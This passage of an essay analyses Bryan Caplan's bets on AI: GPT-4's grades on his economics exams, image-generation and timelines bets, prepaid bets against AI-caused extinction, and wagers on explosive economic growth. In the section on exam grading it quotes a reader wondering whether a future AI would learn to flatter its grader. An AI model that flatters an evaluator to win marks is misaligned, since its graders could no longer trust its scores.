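The 89% probably overstates Caplan's confidence in January. A single AI takes all six exams and a single professor grades them, so the grades will tend to be correlated. Suppose the best AI of 2029 was equally likely to be one that gets A's 80% of the time or one that gets them 20% of the time. Half the grades would still be A's on average, but Barnett would win about 33% of the time. Caplan would still have had a good bet at even odds, but much less reason for confidence.

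Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He did not concede, because he might still win by luck. He also noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay.

### How people took it

In *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, Aaronson welcomed Caplan to "the ranks of the GPT believers" and quoted Caplan's new verdict that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and GPT-4 was the wolf. Aaronson then had GPT-4 take the 2019 final from his course at the University of Texas at Austin, an exam he believed had never been online. GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100, a B, compared with a student average of 74.4.

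Caplan deserves credit for reversing himself quickly. He had a perfect record to protect and could plausibly have blamed the training data, but he tested that explanation and dropped it within weeks. Still, he changed his mind about less than Aaronson's welcome suggests. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he called losing "a reasonable forecast" and said he now expected larger economic effects sooner. But he had expected so little before that the effects could be ten times as big as he had thought, he said, and still not be huge. He said he was still almost always "betting against drama", and pointed out that the telephone dates from the 1870s but took some 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe.

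A reader had seen the weakness in this approach when Caplan announced the bet. Anyone who assumes each new technology has a 95% chance of failing will always predict "no", be right at least 95% of the time, and miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

This is a serious objection, and a good record doesn't answer it. Someone could give each of twenty new technologies a 5% chance of succeeding and then see one succeed. His forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with an excellent Brier score of 0.0475, even though he rated the success no higher than the nineteen failures. If he also bet against all twenty at even odds, he would win nineteen times. That would suit a bettor, but the forecasts would be no use to an investor or a government, for whom missing the one success could do more harm than nineteen false alarms.

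A forecaster can start from a base rate and still adjust it for evidence. A 5% chance means odds of 19 to 1 against, so evidence 19 times as likely for a real breakthrough as for a dud would raise the chance to 50%. Caplan had some evidence in January 2023. As Barnett pointed out, ten years earlier a computer usually could not produce a coherent answer to an economics exam question, let alone a correct one. The improvement from that to a D in a decade was better evidence about the next six years than the D alone. As with the climate bet, Caplan could have started from either of two long-run records, one of hyped technologies and one of steady improvement in this technology, and he chose the first. The second could also have misled him. Readers of his March post argued about self-driving cars, which had also improved quickly until about 2016 and then took much longer to arrive than their makers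 expected.

### What an A measures

Steven Landsburg, a University of Rochester economist whom Caplan quotes in his midterm, got very different results the same April. He reported in *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) that ChatGPT had failed an exam he assembled from recent finals in his second-year course. Readers suggested he try GPT-4, and one of them submitted the questions to it for him. Landsburg reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* that it scored 4 out of 90, up from ChatGPT's 0.

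One question describes 100 identical people who wait in line each day for raspberries at a controlled price. The government starts giving free coffee to the people in line. Each cup costs $1, and the people value it at 75 cents. Students must calculate the social cost. GPT-4 multiplied the 25-cent difference by 100 and answered $25, and Landsburg gave it no points. His answer is $100, because free coffee attracts more people, and the line grows until the extra waiting cancels out the coffee's value to them.

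Caplan graded severely, and his exam had flaws. In another question, he accidentally left out a sentence that his students had been given, and his answer key contained an arithmetic mistake. He acknowledged both errors. But more generous grading would not have made up for GPT-4's mistakes. It kept applying the standard textbook step where the question needed a different one, and one reader remarked that it had fallen into every logical trap.

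The older ChatGPT's results also varied widely by exam. It got a D on Caplan's exam and scored zero on Landsburg's. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, gave it a standardized American test of introductory economics. Compared with students at the end of their course, it ranked in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics.

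Caplan's questions fall between the other two. They often reward knowing what a particular author argued, and sometimes what Caplan argues. On his public policy exam, GPT-4 lost a third of the points on a question about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that an experiment's purpose would be to convince believers that the policy is misguided. One reader of Caplan's post complained that he was taking off points for disagreement with his politics, and another wondered if the next AI would learn to flatter the grader.

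Even a fairly graded A would show less about an AI than about a student. Employers can learn something from students' grades about how hard they work and how quickly they learn. Caplan's *The Case Against Education* argues that degrees raise pay mostly by signaling such traits, and much less by teaching job skills. Employers can't draw the same inferences about an AI, which might write a good essay on the minimum wage without being able to do an economist's job. So the bet is a fair test of Caplan's claim that people were exaggerating what AI could do, but a poor test of how much AI will change the economy.

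### Where the bet stands

As of December 2026 the bet is still open, with a deadline of 30 January 2029. There are no known reports that Caplan has formally conceded or that an AI has taken the six exams.

The bet's terms require an AI to earn A's on five of the six most recent midterms at the time of the test. GPT-4 had earned one A on an eligible kind of exam, and then a second. Aaronson had wrongly described the bet as one that no AI would get an A, and in April 2023 he attributed the lack of a concession to technicalities in how it was structured. The Guardian's interviewer wrongly told Caplan that an AI had already met the five-out-of-six condition.

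Caplan is still likely to lose. The Manifold page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* also lists this bet, and in early 2025 traders on that prediction market gave him a 7% chance of winning. That September, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Aaronson wrote that GPT-5 could help him get unstuck on research proofs, two and a half years after its predecessor earned a B. The strongest models of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they should have little trouble with undergraduate economics. Caplan's remaining hope is that quirks in his exams or grading keep the AI from earning A's on two of the six exams, and that Tabarrok lets those grades stand.

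### Two other bets on AI milestones

The blogger Scott Alexander learned why it matters to wait until a bet's written terms are met, even when the direction is clear. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to combine the parts of a complicated scene correctly. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a stained glass scene in which a woman stands in a library and the raven on her shoulder holds a key. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

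Three months later, Alexander (2022) declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had managed three of the five, with robots standing in for people because Imagen did not generate images of humans. Readers protested. Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labeling company, had his labelers judge the pictures, and they accepted only one. Alexander withdrew his claim. In January 2024, the labelers accepted two of the five from another model, DALL-E 3.

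Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, reported that a version of ChatGPT had got all five prompts right, and the judge named in the terms agreed. He had been right about where the technology was going but had claimed victory almost three years too early. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had met the terms but disputed the suggestion that AI had mastered the general problem. Alexander's own post lent some support to this doubt, since it included a more crowded prompt that the winning model still got wrong.

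Shortly before the exam bet, Barnett had made a mistake in the opposite direction by betting against rapid AI progress. In April 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu thought that people who feared dangerous AI within three to seven years were overstating their case. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, over 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, or 3 to 1 in their own favor for 2030. Two people accepted the offer.

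Some readers objected that the bet did not test the disagreement, because a person could think there was a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years and have no strong view about dishes. Barnett replied that good concrete bets about AI timelines are "really damn hard" to devise. He later criticized himself more harshly, saying that he had not thought carefully about the milestones and that anyone who extended the existing trends in test scores could have seen that he would probably lose.

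By November 2022, Matthew Barnett expected to lose his bet against short AI timelines. Two months later he challenged Caplan, this time betting on faster AI progress. He conceded the timelines bet on 16 March 2023, while he could still technically have won it, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

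## The unsettled bets on AI growth and human extinction

Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity can't profit from an ordinary bet on it, because nobody will be left to pay. Caplan therefore uses prepaid bets. The optimist pays at the start, so the pessimist can spend the money before the predicted extinction. If people are still alive on an agreed date, the pessimist repays a larger sum. Caplan has two such bets open, both ending on 1 January 2030. He also has two bets on whether the world economy will change dramatically, which run into the 2040s.

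### Yudkowsky's losing streak

In January 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, most of which cover odd cases. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, but not if an enthusiast builds one and turns it loose. The possibility that the world is a simulation doesn't count if everyone still appears to be alive.

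In a comment on the announcement, Yudkowsky said he had made two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 and lost both, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had won all his bets, including one that Trump would not concede by Saturday. Yudkowsky therefore proposed to exploit both men's streaks by putting the survival of humanity on Caplan's side. He added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". It was at least half a joke and is not a sound basis for inferring a probability of extinction.

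Caplan also saw it less as a bet on extinction than as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate above inflation at which money doubles in about 13 years. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

### What the lender has to believe

In April 2026, Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" in Caplan's post). Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. Caplan called this a much better deal than the first bet because he would double his money sooner. He added that pessimists should think the opposite, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

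Doubling money in about 3.7 years is a real return of about 21% a year. Let r be the real interest rate and p the chance of extinction before 2030. With interest, Caplan's $250 would grow to 250 × (1 + r)^3.7, while his expected repayment is 500 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p = 1 − (1 + r)^3.7 / 2. At a real interest rate of 2%, $250 would grow to $269, so he gains on average if the chance of extinction is below about 46%. At 5% the threshold falls to 40%, and at 10% to 29%. For the Yudkowsky bet, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 35% at a 2% interest rate.

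Even these figures depend on the assumption that Caplan would otherwise have used the money before 2030. If he would have left it in a savings account, extinction would make the savings worthless too, so lending it would be the better choice unless extinction were certain. His willingness to lend is therefore very weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is.

### A loan by another name

When Caplan announced the first bet, Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. This objection is a serious problem for the pessimist's side. If a bank would lend Colbourn $250 until 2030 at 10% above inflation, he would owe it about $356, compared with $500 to Caplan, and he would repay neither if humanity were gone. The bank loan is better for him however likely he thinks extinction is. For anyone who can borrow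 at less than 21% above inflation, the prepaid bet makes no sense as a way to raise money.

Colbourn had already heard this argument about a larger bet. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, describes sending €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn or his heirs must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. Several commenters told Colbourn to take out a loan. He replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans backed by his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might go higher. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth more than twice the same amount in 2028. His main reason was to show publicly how serious he was.

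Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%, which makes his expected repayment equal to the €10,000 that Grilo sent. So the bet roughly matched his stated belief, before interest. But one commenter complained that people who accept a financial loss for publicity make bets less useful as evidence of belief. Colbourn denied that he expected a loss, because he hoped his investments would more than double if the world survived. That defence depends on another belief, unrelated to extinction, about the returns on startups and cryptocurrency.

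The lender also risks not being repaid. Grilo calculated that he needed to recover at least 60% of the €20,000 to match a 5% return on shares. If Caplan thought there was an 80% chance that Colbourn would pay in a world that survives, his own threshold of 46% would fall to about 33%. If he thought the chance was below 54%, the bet would be a bad one even with no risk of extinction. A reader pointed out in 2017 that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on how devoted he was to his theory.

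Collateral would protect the lender, and Colbourn looked into using his house or an escrow account. But a pessimist who locks up $500 to guarantee repayment has less to spend before the extinction he expects than if he had never made the bet. He benefits only by spending money he would otherwise have kept, which also makes him a risky borrower.

Caplan wrote in 2026 that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. Colbourn came fairly close in 2024, when he was offering to bet up to $250,000 and was prepared to sell a rental property if he lost, though he wanted the money for preventing the catastrophe. Caplan's argument is weaker against people who are worried but far from certain, since somebody who gives extinction a 10% chance still sees a 90% chance of having to repay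 the debt. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become enormously powerful whether or not it turns out to be deadly, which is a reason to save and invest rather than spend.

### Thirty percent in a year

Bets on economic growth avoid most of these difficulties because both sides expect to be alive to collect. They also concern a question on which experts disagree widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI would add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

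Barnett, Caplan's opponent in the exam bet, is near the top of that range. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms they agreed in 2023. Barnett wins if gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. Caplan would then owe him the value at that time of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 share index on 27 July 2023. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan the value of $500 invested the same way. These stakes give Barnett a break-even probability of 20%.

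Barnett set out his reasoning in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Doubling the number of workers, tools and buildings should more than double output, because the extra workers also come up with inventions that everyone can use at once. On this account, growth sped up through most of history as population rose, then stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as families shrank. AI workers would remove the limit set by population growth, because factories can make computers much faster than parents can raise children, and copying software costs almost nothing.

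He also gave a version of the argument that requires no new inventions. By one estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At the price Barnett assumed, a dollar buys 400 seconds of computing at that rate, so an hour costs about $9. If software could do as much useful work per calculation as a brain, and the world put 45% of its output into new computers, a huge share for one kind of machine, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year. Barnett put the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%. If he gave the same chance to a year of 30% growth, his expected gain would be $675 in 2023 index value.

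Caplan answered that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, in resources, distribution, technology and above all politics. He expects regulation to hold AI back as it has held back nuclear power, even without an outright ban. He dismissed the idea that an AI could talk regulators into approving everything, arguing that there is a limit to how persuasive any being can be.

He asked how output could more than double in a year when it takes a decade to get building permits. But the bet requires growth of just over 30%, a rate at which output doubles in about 2.6 years. His argument about permits is weaker against that lower threshold, though 30% is still around ten times normal growth. A reader suggested that countries that adopt AI could outcompete those that resist it. This is possible, but if only a fifth of the world economy escaped the bottlenecks and the rest grew by 3%, that fifth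 would have to grow by about 138% in a year to win the bet.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, found most of them unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor. It did not express high confidence, however, and it listed regulation and physical bottlenecks among the main uncertainties. So Caplan chose good objections, but the review gives little support to his claim that the political ones are "insurmountable". His bet doesn't require them to be, since at these odds he needs only an 80% chance of winning.

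Caplan chose the share index because $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. This choice also changes the odds. Suppose shares would be worth ten times as much after an explosion in growth, but only three times as much without one. Barnett would then win $20,000 or lose $1,500, so in dollar terms he would break even if the chance of an explosion were about 7%. However, an extra dollar matters less to people when everyone has become rich.

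### Feast or famine

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the economy dramatically but is unsure whether for better or worse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out a bet that covers both outcomes. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in any year up to the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17%. The base year and twenty-year term suggest that the two men agreed the bet in late 2024 or 2025, and the announcement was online by January 2026.

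The world economy would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in twenty years. At 3% a year, it would be only 1.8 times as large. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous twenty-year period in history, so Caplan is again betting on the status quo.

Barnett and Karnofsky could easily get different results. Steady growth of 10% would win Karnofsky his bet by 2039 but would never win Barnett his. One year of 31% growth and nineteen ordinary years would win Barnett's bet but leave Karnofsky far short. Karnofsky could also win without AI having any effect, for example if a nuclear war halved output, because the terms don't say what must cause the halving.

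The bet also uses an unusual measure, what GWP "conceptually" was, because Karnofsky worried that official statistics might leave out some of what AI produces, such as things autonomous machines build in space that no human buys or sells. To win, Karnofsky needs only a year in which it is "plausible" that output passed one of the thresholds. That wording favors him, but Caplan decides what is plausible, and he would owe the $5,000 if he lost. His record would also no longer be protected from judgment calls. He promised to try to deserve Karnofsky's trust and is probably sincere, but the Brexit bet had already tempted him to protect his record.

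If either man dies, no money changes hands, but backup judges, starting with Tabarrok, will still name a winner. Either party's death would cancel the bet with Barnett, so it might have no official result even after twenty years.

### Fifteen percent by 2033

In August 2026 five people made a much larger bet with a much earlier deadline. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. They made three separate bets, each at 4 to 1. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

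| | Barnett v. Caplan | Karnofsky v. Caplan | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v. Moll and Ho |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side wins if | World output is over 30% above its previous yearly peak | World output is at least 4 times, or at most half, its 2024 level | US output per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier |
| Deadline | Start of 2043 | End of 2044 | End of 2033 |
| First side's stake / second side's | $500 / $2,000, in share-index value | $1,000 / $5,000, inflation-adjusted | $60,000 / $240,000, inflation-adjusted |
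| First side's break-even | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Settled by | No judge or data series named | Caplan | Official US data, with a neutral arbiter for disputes |

The terms deal with several problems in advance. Growth of about 16% would not count if it only brought output back to its old peak after a 14% fall in a recession. Only humans count in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. For results between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions can't reopen the bet.

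These precise terms limit what the bet can measure. Official data won't capture the strange kinds of production that Karnofsky had in mind, and a boom in China would count only through its effects on American output. The participants will probably all live to see the result because the deadline is early, but this also makes the bet largely a test of how soon growth takes off, since someone who correctly predicts a growth explosion in 2036 would still lose.

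Moll says his disagreement is about timing. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and that standard growth theory allows output to explode too. But they think annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7% annual growth would double output in 15 years, and 16.6% would multiply it by ten.

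One objection to predictions of double-digit growth is that five conditions must all hold, among them that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. This differs from Caplan's argument about permits. If the output of automated goods doubles in a year while the output of everything else stays the same, the economy grows by about 50% when those goods make up half of spending. If their prices have fallen so far that they make up only a tenth of spending, the same doubling adds about 10%, and growth depends mostly on whatever AI still can't do.

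Moll could win the bet even if the argument in his essay is wrong. If American output per person grew by 12% a year from 2029, the essay would be badly wrong, but he would still collect $10,000. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year, so even someone who shares his optimism could reasonably take Moll's side. Tabarrok took Moll's side in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), though he thought neither side was bullshitting.

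The group may have grown since August. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported that Moll was risking $80,000 against $20,000, and listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Hanson on Moll's. Those sums would fit a second $10,000 bet against Moll, but the August document mentions neither Patel nor Hanson.

The stakes are probably too high for anyone to be betting just to end a conversation, but the odds still don't translate directly into beliefs. An AI boom would probably raise the value of any shares Ho owns, so he would pay when he could best afford it. Albanie and Cohen would collect when money mattered less to them, which suggests that they put the chance of fast growth somewhat above 20%. They will also have to trust Ho to pay the $200,000, because no money is in escrow and his reputation is the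 only security.
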